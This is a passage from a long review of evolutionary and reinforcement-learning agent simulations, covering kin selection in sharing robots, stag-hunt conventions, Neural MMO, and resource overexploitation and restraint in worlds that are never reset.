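This fit is impressive because the robots broke several assumptions that biologists usually make when they apply the rule, including that each mutation has only a small effect and that genes act independently. In the two combinations that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, a single moderate mutation changed a robot's foraging by more than a quarter in 40% of cases for one and 44% for the other. The effect of one mutation depended on another gene in nearly 60% of cases.

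Waibel and colleagues assumed that the fitness gains and losses from sharing simply add up. A shared item was worth the same whether the recipients were generous or selfish, and whether or not anyone else had shared. This excludes cases like two wolves that can bring down an elk together but catch nothing alone, and the researchers acknowledge that such synergy is common in nature.

*The inclusive fitness controversy*, a review from 2017, explains that the most general form of the rule defines *r*, *b* and *c* as statistics of the population. This form covers all cases of natural selection, whether or not relatives are involved, and biologists disagree about how much it explains. Experiments with sharing robots could hardly have refuted it. They tested whether a cost and a benefit set in advance predict what small, complex networks will evolve to do, which is more useful to know for anyone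 building a simulation.

The robots had a built-in switch for sharing, but relatedness also affects cooperation without one. Floreano and Keller describe an earlier experiment in which ten robots could push small tokens alone or large ones together. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned a point for every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, related robots evolved to push the large tokens together, while unrelated ones pushed the small tokens. When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* also reports a difference between kin and strangers, with helping between clones reaching high rates in 500 generations.

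### Escaping a poor convention

Relatedness doesn't guarantee the best outcome. In the 2007 experiment, clone populations under group selection that signalled poison foraged worse than those that signalled food, yet none of them switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations. Switching required the signal and the response to it to change at once. A mutant group that lit up near food would have driven its own members away from it, and one that approached blue light would have steered into the poison. Populations with less consistent poison signals had less to lose by switching, and four of them did, three made up of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under group selection.

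Biologists study this kind of trap with the stag hunt, a game in which hunting the better prey is worthwhile only if one's partner does the same. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* compared standard game-theory simulations with simulated robots under identical settings. The game-theory populations always moved from solitary to joint hunting, but only one of 30 robot populations did. In the abstract model, a single mutation turns a solitary hunter into a cooperative one, but robots need several because they have to evolve both a preference for different prey and the ability to coordinate with a partner.

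Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020), in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, found an escape that requires neither relatives nor group selection. Their robots hunted in pairs. Each robot earned 125 points if both stayed on the same boar and 250 if both stayed on the same stag. A robot that hunted alone earned nothing. The researchers first made stags worthless for 3,000 generations, so that 30 populations evolved to hunt boars. They then restored the reward for stags and let the populations evolve for 6,000 more generations.

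No population switched with one boar and one stag in the arena, but 12 of the 30 did with nine of each. In the crowded arena, two robots that both preferred boars still had to end up at the same one. They evolved to circle each other, which kept the partner in view and let either robot join the other at its prey.

This habit can turn a harmful mutation into a useful one. Suppose a mutation makes a robot go for stags one time in ten. If its partner heads for the boar regardless, the mutant earns nothing on those occasions, and its average payoff falls from 125 to 112.5. If its partner follows, the average rises to 0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 250 = 137.5, so selection can build on the mutation step by step. The robots had evolved to adjust to a partner because it helped them catch boars, and their escape from boar hunting was a side effect.

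Bernard and colleagues then let mutations duplicate a robot's entire network, with the two robots in a pair using different copies. One copy evolved to lead and the other to follow, and 22 of the 30 populations switched to stags. When they allowed duplication but made both robots use the same copy, 16 populations switched. The division of roles therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, though a difference of six populations in 30 could partly be luck.

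Stag hunting takes much longer to evolve by chance alone. Bernard and colleagues made 100,000 random mutants of one good boar hunter. Only 192 had more than a 1% chance of hunting a stag, and none hunted stags exclusively.

### What the designs leave open

The Lausanne robots could not recognise or remember one another. That made relatedness easy to control, since no robot could favour its kin, but it also ruled out returning favours, avoiding known cheats and building a reputation. Their small networks may also have limited what evolved. For example, a robot with no memory beyond a second or two can't lead a rival away from the food and then go back to it.

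The designers also fixed the range of signals by supplying only one blue light and a camera channel to detect it. Evolution could give the light a meaning but could not add a second signal or another way to check the first. Later work has widened the task. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), robots could use a dedicated channel to tell others where to find food, as honeybees do with their waggle dance.

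The assigned groups are a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to apply these results to a free-running world, where neighbours are often relatives but also compete for the same food and space. Mitri points to theoretical work in which this local competition cancels the advantage of helping related neighbours. The Lausanne robots avoided this problem because clones helped one another within a group but competed with the whole population for places in the next generation. A relatedness of 0.5 may therefore favour less helping in a simulated landscape than it did in the arena.

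The experimenters also chose to use group selection. An engineer who wants a useful swarm can rank whole groups, but no program ranks them in a world where agents breed whenever they have enough energy. Some of the results may still carry over to such worlds. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes NoiseWorld, a simulation in which communication evolved without a fitness function or enforced group selection. Its agents reproduced when they came close together, and a random agent died at each birth. However, their controllers were evolving equations rather than neural networks, and both agents benefit from finding a partner. A 2024 simulation of parents feeding their offspring, which also had no fitness function, examined the harder case of help that puts the helper at a disadvantage.

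## Neural MMO: large populations that learn rather than evolve, 2019–2025

Neural MMO is a simulated world in which more than a hundred neural-network agents compete for food and water and can kill one another. Reinforcement learning trains the agents to stay alive. They don't evolve, because they never reproduce or inherit mutated networks. A "population" in Neural MMO is a group of agents that all use the same network. Results from Neural MMO can show how agents adapt to competition, but not which inherited traits natural selection would favour.

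Joseph Suarez started Neural MMO during an internship at OpenAI and continued it at MIT. He modelled it on massively multiplayer online games, or MMOs, in which many players share a persistent world.

### Food, water and three ways to attack

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) described the first version in *Neural MMO*. The world is a map of square tiles. Agents appear at its edges with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health, and use one unit of food and one of water per step. An agent that has run out of both loses two units of health per step, so one that never finds food or water dies after about 37 steps.

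Moving next to water restores 5 units of water, and the supply never runs out. Moving onto a forest tile provides 5 units of food and strips the tile. A stripped tile has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step, so regrowth takes 40 steps on average and a tile supplies at most one unit of food every eight steps. An agent needs the yield of at least eight forest tiles, and 128 agents need more than a thousand. But a stripped tile's chance of regrowing never changes, so agents are under as little pressure to show restraint as in Polyworld.

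Agents can attack in three styles.

| Style | Damage | Range in tiles | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 | None |
| Ranged | 2 | 2 | None |
| Mage | 1 | 3 | Freezes the target for two steps |

Each point of damage also transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A single melee attack kills a healthy agent and can bring in as much food as two forest tiles. Suarez and colleagues deliberately made melee too strong, to check that agents would respond to it. Trained agents used melee more than random networks did, and they learned to keep their distance from others because whoever struck first won.

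This is weak evidence of aggression, because the rules reward attacks and the agents had little choice about making them. They could choose to stand still but not to refrain from attacking, and the program always picked the agent with the lowest health as the target.

*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) added skill levels that rise with use. Agents can carry more food the more they eat, and they hit harder and more accurately the more they fight.

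### How a population learns from a death

In the 2019 version, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. The program discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so an agent that lives *T* more steps earns

*G* = (1 − 0.99^*T*) / 0.01.

Living 37 steps is worth 31 points and living 200 steps is worth 87, but no lifetime is worth more than 100. The network also learns to predict this total from what an agent observes. If *V* is the prediction, the basic change to the weights θ after an agent sees *x* and takes action *a* is

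Δθ = α (*G* − *V*) ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*).

This resembles the rule in Ackley and Littman's world, except that the experimenters define the reward, and the size of the prediction error matters as well as its sign. If the network predicted 60 points and the agent then earned 70, the action becomes more likely. If the agent earned only 40, the action becomes less likely, and the change is twice as strong because the error is twice as large.

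Suarez and colleagues ran 100 worlds at once and trained a network shared by all the agents in a population on their combined experience. When an agent starves, its experience helps to correct the shared network, and its replacement starts with the improved version, whereas in an evolving population the other agents would learn nothing from its death.

The calculation credits each agent only with its own survival. Version 1.3 never resets the world during training, so agents fare worse if earlier ones have stripped the ground, but the program doesn't trace these losses back to the earlier agents' actions.

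### Crowded agents travel further

On a fixed map, the agents covered more ground as their number rose, although nothing rewarded exploration directly. When the map varied, populations of every size explored well and the effect was harder to see.

In a further experiment, Suarez and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight populations together, each with up to 16 agents, so the worlds held up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents. They then merged the agents from two of these settings into one world and compared how long they lived. In every comparison, the agents from the more crowded setting lived longer. However, the experiment varied the numbers of agents and networks together, so it can't show which of them helped.

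Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* by training one shared network without combat and changing only the maximum number of agents.

| Maximum number of agents in training | Mean lifetime (steps) | Mean distance from starting point (tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Agents from the smallest population had learned to forage only near where they started, and they starved when the researchers put them in a crowd. Each population trained for one day, so the larger ones may also have benefited from more experience. The published figures do not show how much results would vary between repeated training runs.

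The likely mechanism is that a crowd eats the nearby food, so agents that go further eat more. Any process that favours better foragers, whether it is reinforcement learning or evolution, will then favour travelling. The evolved Polyworld agents that spread out between two food bands were responding to the same kind of depletion.

### Populations that settle in different places

Suarez and colleagues also varied the number of populations, each with its own network. With one population, agents tended to take a single path deep into the map. With eight, they took many shorter paths, and each population concentrated in its own region. With 32, according to the 2020 paper, the populations had run out of distinct ways to explore.

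If two networks both send their agents north, each agent finds less food than it would alone, so a chance move east earns more than the network predicted and becomes more likely. As one population shifts east, the north becomes less crowded for the other, which gains less by leaving. A small initial difference can therefore grow into a lasting division without either population having a built-in preference.

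Separate evolving lineages could divide up a map in the same way, so this finding too is mostly about competition. Suarez and colleagues also suggest that rivals push each population to discover a single advantageous skill, but their maps show only where agents went, not their skills. The division of the map also became noisy when fighting gave agents a reason to approach one another.

### Fighting when only survival counts

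The 2021 experiments provide better evidence about aggression. Up to 256 agents shared a map of 128 by 128 tiles, and their only reward signal was a penalty of 1 for dying. The agents first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another. Finally they learned to target computer-controlled characters that didn't fight back and dropped equipment when they died.

Agents that only foraged lived for 132 steps on average, while those that also fought lived for 52. Each fighting agent killed one other agent on average, so most deaths must have been killings. These agents all shared one network and would have lived longer if none of them had attacked. Training still led them to fight, because an attack could help the attacker and the program didn't penalize it for the victim's death.

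This shows that agents can become violent without being rewarded for killing, if the rules make violence useful. But the networks were far from the best possible foragers. A hand-written foraging program survived for 252 steps on the same maps. On maps with 64 times the area, it survived for 3,224 steps, compared with 356 for the learned foragers. Better foragers might have gained less from fighting.

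Cooperation was harder to produce. Suarez and colleagues put 128 agents into teams of four that shared their rewards, but the agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented attacks on teammates and rewarded attacks on others. Even then, the teams split into pairs that fought other pairs.

### Professions, a market and competitions

Later versions added items that agents could own and trade. In *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, Suarez and Isola (2022) introduced eight professions, each of which makes items that others need. Agents can offer items for gold on a global market, where any other agent can buy them. The system has 161 types of item, according to *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suarez and Isola hoped the system would help researchers study how agents come to specialise. They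 supplied a hand-written agent for each profession, so those agents specialised by design.

Three competitions tested what other people's agents would do in these worlds. Their scoring rewarded different things.

| Competition | Fighting | Equipment or wealth | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2022 | Up to 21 points for defeating opponents | Up to 21 points for equipment | No market |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 0.5 points per kill | No points | No points |
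| NeurIPS 2023 | Some of the tasks | Some of the tasks | Some of the tasks |

*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of these, held at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. Sixteen teams of eight agents shared each map, and a team earned the full 21 points for fighting if one of its members defeated six opponents. Chen and colleagues report an arms race between hand-written and trained entries, but it was driven by people revising their submissions.

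The second competition, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is more informative about trade because it gave no points for trading. The team that survived longest earned 10 points, the next 6, and so on down to zero (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023, *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*). Kills also earned points, so a team that came second and killed nine opponents outscored a team that survived longest but killed no one, by 10.5 points to 10. From step 240, a damaging fog closed in by one tile every 16 steps and pushed the survivors together.

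Most entrants played cautiously to earn the survival points. The winner, realikun, fought more. Liu and colleagues think that fighting early made realikun's agents strong enough to beat the cautious teams once the fog made combat unavoidable. That is plausible, but the scoring also rewarded kills directly. Rewards shaped the behaviour of the organisers' own practice opponents too. A version that Liu and colleagues called "reckless" became "ruthless" after training with an extra reward and "coward" after training with penalties.

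When their 12-item packs filled up, agents tended to keep weapons and healing potions and sell other things. They generally asked more for higher-level items but sometimes cut the price of the very best ones. Liu and colleagues call some of this trading human-like, but they don't say which entries set these prices, and some entries were scripts written by people. They also didn't measure whether other agents went short, and a weapon is useful even to an agent that never trades, so keeping weapons doesn't establish hoarding.

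The third competition used *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), which can give each agent its own task. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the entries on 63 tasks, which included fighting, using items and making money in the market. A team called Takeru and Yao Feng shared first place, with Takeru completing 25.2% of its tasks and Yao Feng 24.9%. The third-place entry completed 12.6% and the organisers' baseline 6.4%.

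Both winners removed the actions for giving away items and gold, Takeru because the scoring ignored teamwork and Feng because giving seldom helped. Their agents had no way to give, so the lack of sharing is not evidence that competition makes agents selfish. Saidinesh Pola, who placed third, instead gave agents a bonus of 0.03 for each gift and 0.00056 for each kill.

The winners also added rewards for much of what their agents were meant to learn. Feng rewarded damage to others, better armour and, to discourage useless purchases, increases in gold. Takeru kept the baseline's bonus for new kinds of event, such as causing damage, buying and selling. Takeru also tried discouraging attacks on other players so that agents would live longer, but this brought no significant improvement. These results help engineers decide what to reward, but provide little evidence about which behaviours would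 appear without such rewards.

### What learning leaves out

Hamilton's rule has no role in any of this training. In the 2019 world, an agent could see whether another belonged to its own population, but killing a copy of itself carried no penalty. We therefore can't infer from the violence in Neural MMO how evolved agents would treat their kin.

Neural MMO also can't simulate parental care, inherited restraint or the burden of having children, because its agents have no descendants. The networks within a population are also identical, so selection has no differences to act on. Later simulations evolved populations of 60,000 agents, so the number of agents isn't the obstacle.

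*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) describes a case halfway between learning and evolution, in which success changes population sizes. Agents live on separate islands and belong to species, and all members of a species share a network. If a species earns more reward on one island, the program tends to send more of its members there in the next round, but the species' total number stays fixed. In one game, young clams could settle immediately for a modest reward or swim to distant patches of food. Clams that trained alone settled at once, while those from crowded islands learned to reach the patches and still did so when tested alone. Populations fixed at 32 also found the patches, but less reliably. In another game, agents earned more by repeatedly eating one type of shrub, and eating it helped the other type to grow. Four species did better than one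 because different networks could specialise in different shrubs. Leibo and colleagues aptly compare their method to migration, since a successful species moves to where it does well, but a failing one never dies out and no agent passes a mutation to a child.

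## Overexploitation and restraint in worlds that are never reset, 2015–2024

Agents in Polyworld and Neural MMO can't damage their food supply by eating too much. But in pastures and fisheries, new grass and fish come from those left uneaten, so a population that eats too much now will have less to eat later. Several researchers have built this kind of regrowth into simulated worlds. If the world is also never reset, each generation has to live on whatever the last one left.

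Such a world can produce a tragedy of the commons, a term the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Anyone who takes more from a shared resource keeps the whole gain, while all its users share the damage. If they all follow this incentive, they ruin the resource and end up worse off than if they had all held back.

### Ten agents on one pasture

*Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024) models the pasture as a single amount of food, with no map. The pasture starts with 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% at each step. An agent starts with 100 units of energy, uses 2 per step and can harvest up to 5. Greedy agents always harvest. Moderate agents harvest only when their energy is below 50, so in the long run they take 2 units per step on average.

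If the pasture grows before the agents eat, regrowth starts at 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 units per agent. That is more than moderate agents need, so the pasture lasts. If every agent takes 5 units, the food left per agent after *t* steps is

*R* = 1,000 − 500 × 1.005^*t*,

which reaches zero when 1.005^*t* = 2, after about 139 steps. By then each agent has saved about 517 units, which keep it alive for another 258 steps. All of them are dead by about step 400, on a pasture that could have fed them indefinitely.

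Ten agents share 5,000 units, which regrow by 25 units in the first step.

| Greedy agents | Moderate agents | Food taken per step | What happens to the pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | Grows |
| 1 | 9 | 23 | Grows |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | Empties after about 650 steps |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | Empties after about 250 steps |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | Empties after about 139 steps |

The pasture can therefore support one greedy agent but not two, if the moderate agents take 2 units per step from the start. In the actual model, the moderate agents have enough energy to fast for the first 25 steps. If nothing limits the pasture's size, it grows enough in that time to support a second greedy agent, but not a third.

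The moderate agents also starve first. In the table's case of two greedy agents, each moderate agent has about 50 units when the pasture empties and starves within 25 steps, while each greedy agent has saved about 2,060 units and lives for another 1,030 steps.

Payne and colleagues then used neural networks to choose between greedy and moderate harvesting. Each agent had its own collection of 30 networks and used one of them at each step. The program set that network's fitness according to the logarithm of the agent's energy, bred a new network from two of the fitter ones, and discarded the worst. The networks evolved inside each agent during its life, but the agents themselves did not reproduce.

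In 30 runs with ten agents each, the agents quickly became greedy, used up the pasture and died. Lone agents did the same, so competition can't be the whole explanation. The program scored each network by the agent's energy at the time, and the damage to the pasture came too late to lower the scores of the networks that caused it. In an earlier experiment that restarted the world after each death, a lone agent did become moderate after a few episodes.

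When Payne and colleagues gave the networks a memory of the last 25 observations and a choice of several energy thresholds, lone agents often reduced their harvest in time, but groups of ten survived the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. Although the networks could now respond to the decline, an agent that held back still left food for others to take.

These agents had no descendants, so the experiment can't show whether selection over many generations would favour restraint. It is still a useful baseline, because it shows that neuroevolution produces overexploitation even without a rival when the score depends on current energy.

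### Leaving before the food is gone

In *The Hunger Games*, Aubert-Kato, Witkowski and Ikegami (2015) studied agents that searched a two-dimensional map for patches of food and could avoid exhausting a patch by going elsewhere. The strategies that evolved ranged from frugal to greedy. The paper compares these extremes to the dove and the hawk in the game of chicken, where the dove gives way and the hawk doesn't. In the simulation, an agent gave way by leaving a patch, and the food it left behind kept the patch from disappearing.

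A population could keep any of these strategies as long as no other population shared its world. But when the researchers put separately evolved groups together, one group always came to dominate. Its agents left a patch after using much, but not all, of the food. The population's size then rose and fell with the food supply.

Leaving food behind can be an agent's own best strategy, even though it looks generous. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) explains the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Under this theorem, a forager does best to leave a patch when its rate of gain there drops below the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

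Suppose a patch yields 8 units of food in the first step, then 6, 4 and 2, and the next patch is four steps away.

| Steps spent in the patch | Food eaten | Total steps, including travel | Food per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 2.50 |

The best forager leaves the patch after three steps, with 2 units still uneaten. If the next patch were eight steps away, it would do better to eat those units before leaving. Neither decision depends on regrowth or on other agents. The agents in *The Hunger Games* that left patches at the right time may therefore have been foraging well for themselves, with the survival of the patch as a side effect.

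### A million steps without a reset

The 2015 agents reproduced according to a fitness score. In 2023, Hamon and colleagues used no such score and let a population live in one world for a million steps without resetting anything. Their grid is 400 by 200 cells and starts with 330 agents and 16,000 food items. They write of thousands of agents, but their listed settings cap the population at 1,000.

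Food can appear on an empty cell in two ways. It can spread from a neighbouring cell, with a probability that depends on the local climate, or it can appear spontaneously, which is rare but possible anywhere. The climate gets steadily harsher from one side of the map to the other. The published settings give these average waits:

| Climate | Food in a neighbouring cell? | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait in steps |
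|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | 0.00205 | About 490 |
| Best | No | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
| Harshest | Yes | 0.00007 | About 14,300 |
| Harshest | No | 0.00005 | 20,000 |

In the best climate, leaving an item uneaten makes regrowth on each neighbouring cell about 41 times as likely. An isolated item has four such cells, so it produces a new item about every 122 steps. An agent uses one meal's worth of energy every 40 steps, so about three well-spaced items can feed it for life if it eats only the new growth. If it eats those three as well, the whole 15-by-15-cell area it can see will produce a meal only about every 89 steps. In the harshest climate, an agent gains almost nothing by sparing food.

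Each agent's controller has a memory and receives the view around the agent, the agent's last action and whether it has just eaten. It doesn't receive the agent's energy level, so it can respond to hunger only by keeping track of recent meals. An agent can move in one of four directions or stay put. There is no action for eating, so an agent can spare a piece of food only by staying off the cell that holds it.

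Reproduction follows the minimal criterion described earlier, and the only energy threshold in the published settings is zero. An agent can therefore have its maximum of four children on about a dozen well-timed meals, and eating more does not increase that number.

### Boom, crash and two ways of life

Hamon and colleagues describe one run in detail. Food was plentiful at first, so agents that moved a lot did well and the population grew. The growing population ate food faster than it returned and came close to a tragedy of the commons. By about step 200,000, food had become scarce and agents that hardly moved had become more common. Both kinds of agent persisted from then on.

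Some agents travelled across the map in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across, including food that had appeared far from any other. Other agents stayed near a patch of food, ate now and then, and waited for it to spread. Their children were born beside the same patch. Average lifespan rose for a while and then levelled off, which suggests that the agents were getting better at surviving even as food became scarcer.

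Travellers can survive on a map that the population has stripped of food. Spontaneous growth on 80,000 empty cells produces about four items per step, enough to meet the energy needs of about 160 agents if they find every item. This supply can't run out, because it doesn't depend on existing food. That makes this world easier to survive in than the pasture, where food doesn't grow back once a field is empty.

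The population and its food supply kept rising and falling throughout the run. Hamon and colleagues compare this to the cycles in the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey equations, with agents as the predators and food as the prey. More food leads to more agents, which eat the food down until their own numbers fall and the food recovers. Griffith and Yaeger saw an irregular version of the same cycle in Polyworld.

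The delay between food becoming scarce and agents starving probably makes the crashes worse. A fully fed agent takes 120 steps to run out of energy and dies after another 200 steps without any. A population can therefore stay large for about 320 steps after food becomes scarce, and it keeps eating whatever regrows during that time.

### Whether nine agents in fifty were restrained

To find out whether individual agents held back from eating, Hamon and colleagues tested 50 agents from the end of this run, one at a time, in small worlds with little, moderate or plentiful food. Food didn't regrow and the agents couldn't reproduce. An agent's greediness, *G*, is the share of 20-step windows with food in view in which it ate.

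Nine of the 50 agents, which Hamon and colleagues call sustainable foragers, were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. The others showed no significant difference between the worlds, which fits the travellers' habit of eating whatever they meet. At a 5% significance level, two or three of the 50 would be expected to show a difference by chance, so nine is more than luck would easily explain. But all 50 came from one population and may have been closely related, so they aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence.

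The measure can also make an agent with a fixed rule look as if it adjusts to the amount of food. Suppose an agent always pauses for 40 steps after each meal. In a rich world, it has food in view in all ten windows and eats in five, so *G* is 0.5. In a poor world, it has food in view in only four windows, far enough apart for each pause to have ended, and it eats in all four, so *G* is 1. The agent would still leave food uneaten in a rich patch, which might help the patch to spread, but that would be a simpler achievement than the one the paper claims.

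An agent can also score low without sacrificing anything. Because it can store only three meals' worth of energy, it wastes part of any meal it eats when it has more than two stored. An agent that eats every 40 steps replaces all the energy it uses, but it also scores only 0.5 in a rich world.

In a further test, the sampled agents could reproduce, and new agents appeared after 20 steps. Average consumption per agent then rose at every level of food. Hamon and colleagues conclude that the restrained agents became greedier under competition. That may be right, but the average covers all 50 sampled agents, most of them unrestrained, so it doesn't show what the nine restrained agents did. In the recordings, the agents rushed at first, then slowed down, spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

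### How often a population lasted

The results of the five runs Hamon and colleagues launched are less encouraging than their conclusion that agents under a minimal criterion learn sustainable behaviour.

| Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 | The population collapsed after several generations |
| 1 | Travellers and stay-at-home foragers coexisted |
| 1 | Travellers dominated, and stay-at-home foragers appeared only briefly |

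The researchers had also tuned the settings to find a stable world, because rapid growth of food and agents easily ended in collapse. Two of the five runs survived, which is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so we can't say how likely a new run is to last.

Neither of the two surviving populations kept its world green. In the run with both ways of life, most of the map was permanently bare, and large patches remained only in a few places, mainly in a corner. In the other run, the agents had stripped the patches everywhere and lived on spontaneous growth. This second population survived with almost no restraint, so a population's survival isn't evidence that its members hold back.

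Hamon and colleagues suggest that the patches themselves caused the two runs to diverge. Staying beside a large patch is a good strategy where such patches survive. Without them, agents have to travel, and they eat isolated items before those items can grow into patches. Each state of the map therefore tends to maintain itself, and chance events early in a run might decide which one develops. Comparing two runs isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

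The study shows that restraint can appear without a fitness function in a world where agents inherit the damage their ancestors did, but not that restraint is the usual result.

### Three reasons to leave food uneaten

Restraint could have evolved in this world because it helped an agent immediately, protected the agent's future meals, or helped the agent's relatives.

Restraint can directly benefit the individual that practises it. *Optimally Frugal Foraging* (Bénichou, 2017) models a single forager that wanders at random over food that never regrows. The forager can live longer if it ignores food until it is close to starving, because a meal can't fill it beyond its capacity and waiting reduces waste. A forager with a greater capacity should wait until it is closer to starvation. The agents of Hamon and colleagues have a similar limit, and extra meals bring them no extra children, so selection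 would do little to favour eating all the time, even if each agent lived alone.

An agent may also preserve a patch for its own later use. In the best climate, food beside a surviving item grows back after about 490 steps on average, which is within an agent's maximum lifespan. But agents in this world cannot keep others out, so this can work only where few others come by, and a single traveller can end it. This fits the run in which the patches survived mainly in a corner of the map.

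Finally, the uneaten food may feed the agent's children, which are born on its cell. In Hamilton's rule, the cost *c* of leaving food that the agent couldn't have used is almost zero, so selection would favour leaving it even if the agents nearby were only distant relatives. But competition between related neighbours can cancel this advantage. In the small test worlds, average consumption rose when newcomers arrived, even though they were all descendants of the agent being tested. The agents may have been unable to tell relatives from strangers.

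Experiments could separate these explanations. Placing each newborn on a random cell would remove most of the benefit to kin but leave parents beside their own patches. Moving adults at random intervals as well would remove the benefit of holding a patch, so any restraint that still evolved would have to benefit the individual almost immediately. Hamon and colleagues tried neither, and they leave open whether births close to the parent led to kin selection and how much the controllers' memory helps agents adjust during their lives.

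### Robots that could take part of a meal

Two earlier experiments provide better evidence about kin. Montanier and Bredeche (2011), in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, simulated 100 robots and 800 food items. Each item held up to 50 units of energy, and a robot's neural network determined how much of it the robot took. The item then disappeared for a time proportional to the amount taken. If a full harvest removed it for 400 steps, a harvest of 40 units removed it for 320.

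Robots continually broadcast slightly mutated copies of their genomes to others nearby. After 400 steps, each robot deleted its own genome and picked one at random from those it had received. A genome therefore spread if its robots stayed active and met many others, even though there was no fitness function. A robot that ran out of energy lost its genome and stood still until it received another.

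Montanier and Bredeche counted only the food that a robot had room to store but didn't take:

cost = min(50, room left in the battery) − energy taken,

or zero if the result is negative. A robot with room for 30 units that takes 20 pays a cost of 10. If it has no room, it pays nothing, however much it leaves. This avoids the problem with greediness, where an agent that can't use more food can look restrained.

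The experiments used 16 regrowth times, with 600 runs of each. When a fully harvested item returned in fewer than 100 steps, robots typically left almost none of the food they could have stored. When regrowth took 100 steps or more, they left some of it. At the slowest setting, 400 steps, the 800 items could supply at most 100 units per step, exactly what 100 active robots would use, and many robots were inactive.

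Montanier and Bredeche then changed how robots chose their next genome. Each robot compared three of the genomes it had received and kept the one most similar to its previous genome, which made the population more closely related. The amount that robots gave up through restraint roughly doubled, both at 200 steps and at 400. This supports the kin explanation better than anything in the 2023 study, because the researchers changed relatedness and restraint changed with it.

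The extra restraint didn't help the population. Fewer robots stayed active, and extinctions were about as common as before. Another result also suggests that the robots were holding back too much. When the researchers moved populations from the slowest regrowth to regrowth twice as fast, restraint fell and the number of active robots rose. Over the following generations, restraint increased again and the number of active robots fell. Montanier and Bredeche couldn't fully explain why the better strategy didn't last. Selection may not settle on the amount of restraint that feeds the most agents.

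In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* (2013), Montanier and Bredeche studied how far robots travelled. They forced robots to leave either 5 or 40 of the 50 units in each item, and let their movements evolve. When they compared the evolved robots under identical conditions, those that had been forced to leave 40 units covered less ground. Kin selection predicts this link, since robots that stay close together are more likely to be related. But the result fits patch holding just as well, because an item that loses only 10 units returns five times as fast as one that loses 50, which makes staying nearby more worthwhile for the robot itself.

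When the amount of food left uneaten could also evolve, it stayed at zero while food was easy to find. After the researchers began to slow regrowth, the amount rose to about 5 units and stayed near that level. They kept lengthening the regrowth time until all 500 populations had died out.

| Amount left uneaten | How populations fared as regrowth slowed |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 units | Most survivors in the earlier stages, but all extinct before the end |
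| Fixed at 40 units | Most survivors in a later, harsher period |
| Free to evolve | Seldom the best, but a few lasted until the very end |

Strong restraint was an advantage only when food was very scarce. Evolution produced modest restraint, which worked tolerably well under a wide range of conditions.

### Why hoarding hardly appears

The three-meal limit in the world of Hamon and colleagues allows little hoarding. The robots of Montanier and Bredeche could store enough energy for 800 steps in the first study and 400 in the second, but each genome controlled a robot for only 400 steps. Any leftover energy stayed with the robot and helped the next genome that controlled it. In such worlds, the absence of large stockpiles is weak evidence about what selection would favour if agents could build them.

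The pasture of Payne and colleagues is an exception because nothing there limits, in practice, how much energy an agent can store. In the calculation with two greedy agents, each ends up with about 2,060 units while eight others starve, which is hoarding. But the networks' fitness rose with the agent's energy, so selection in effect rewarded stockpiling. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents would hoard if extra energy helped them only by keeping them alive or feeding their children.

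The closest behavior to hoarding in the never-reset worlds is staying beside food without eating it. The patch works as a store outside the body that has no fixed limit and can even grow. But any passing agent can eat from it, and the agent staying there can't carry the food away or defend it. That agent also eats less than it could, so it isn't taking more than its share. To find out whether these agents would hoard, researchers would have to let them carry food or keep others away from it, make the stored food useful later in life or to their children, and then record whether others went short.

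## Parents that evolved to feed their offspring, 2024

In the never-reset worlds described so far, an agent could help others only by leaving food uneaten, and it often lost nothing by doing so. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) let agents give away energy they already had. Where infants struggled to survive alone, agents evolved to feed their own young. This is the clearest case of agents evolving to help others at a loss to themselves without a fitness function that rewarded it.

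The world is a grid of 100 by 100 tiles that can hold up to 2,500 agents. It starts with 2,000 agents, all with random weights. Each bare tile has a 0.3% chance of sprouting a plant at each step, regardless of what is growing nearby, so overeating doesn't slow later growth.

| Event | Effect on energy |
|---|---|
| Birth | The child starts with 65 units |
| Each step | Lose 0.1 |
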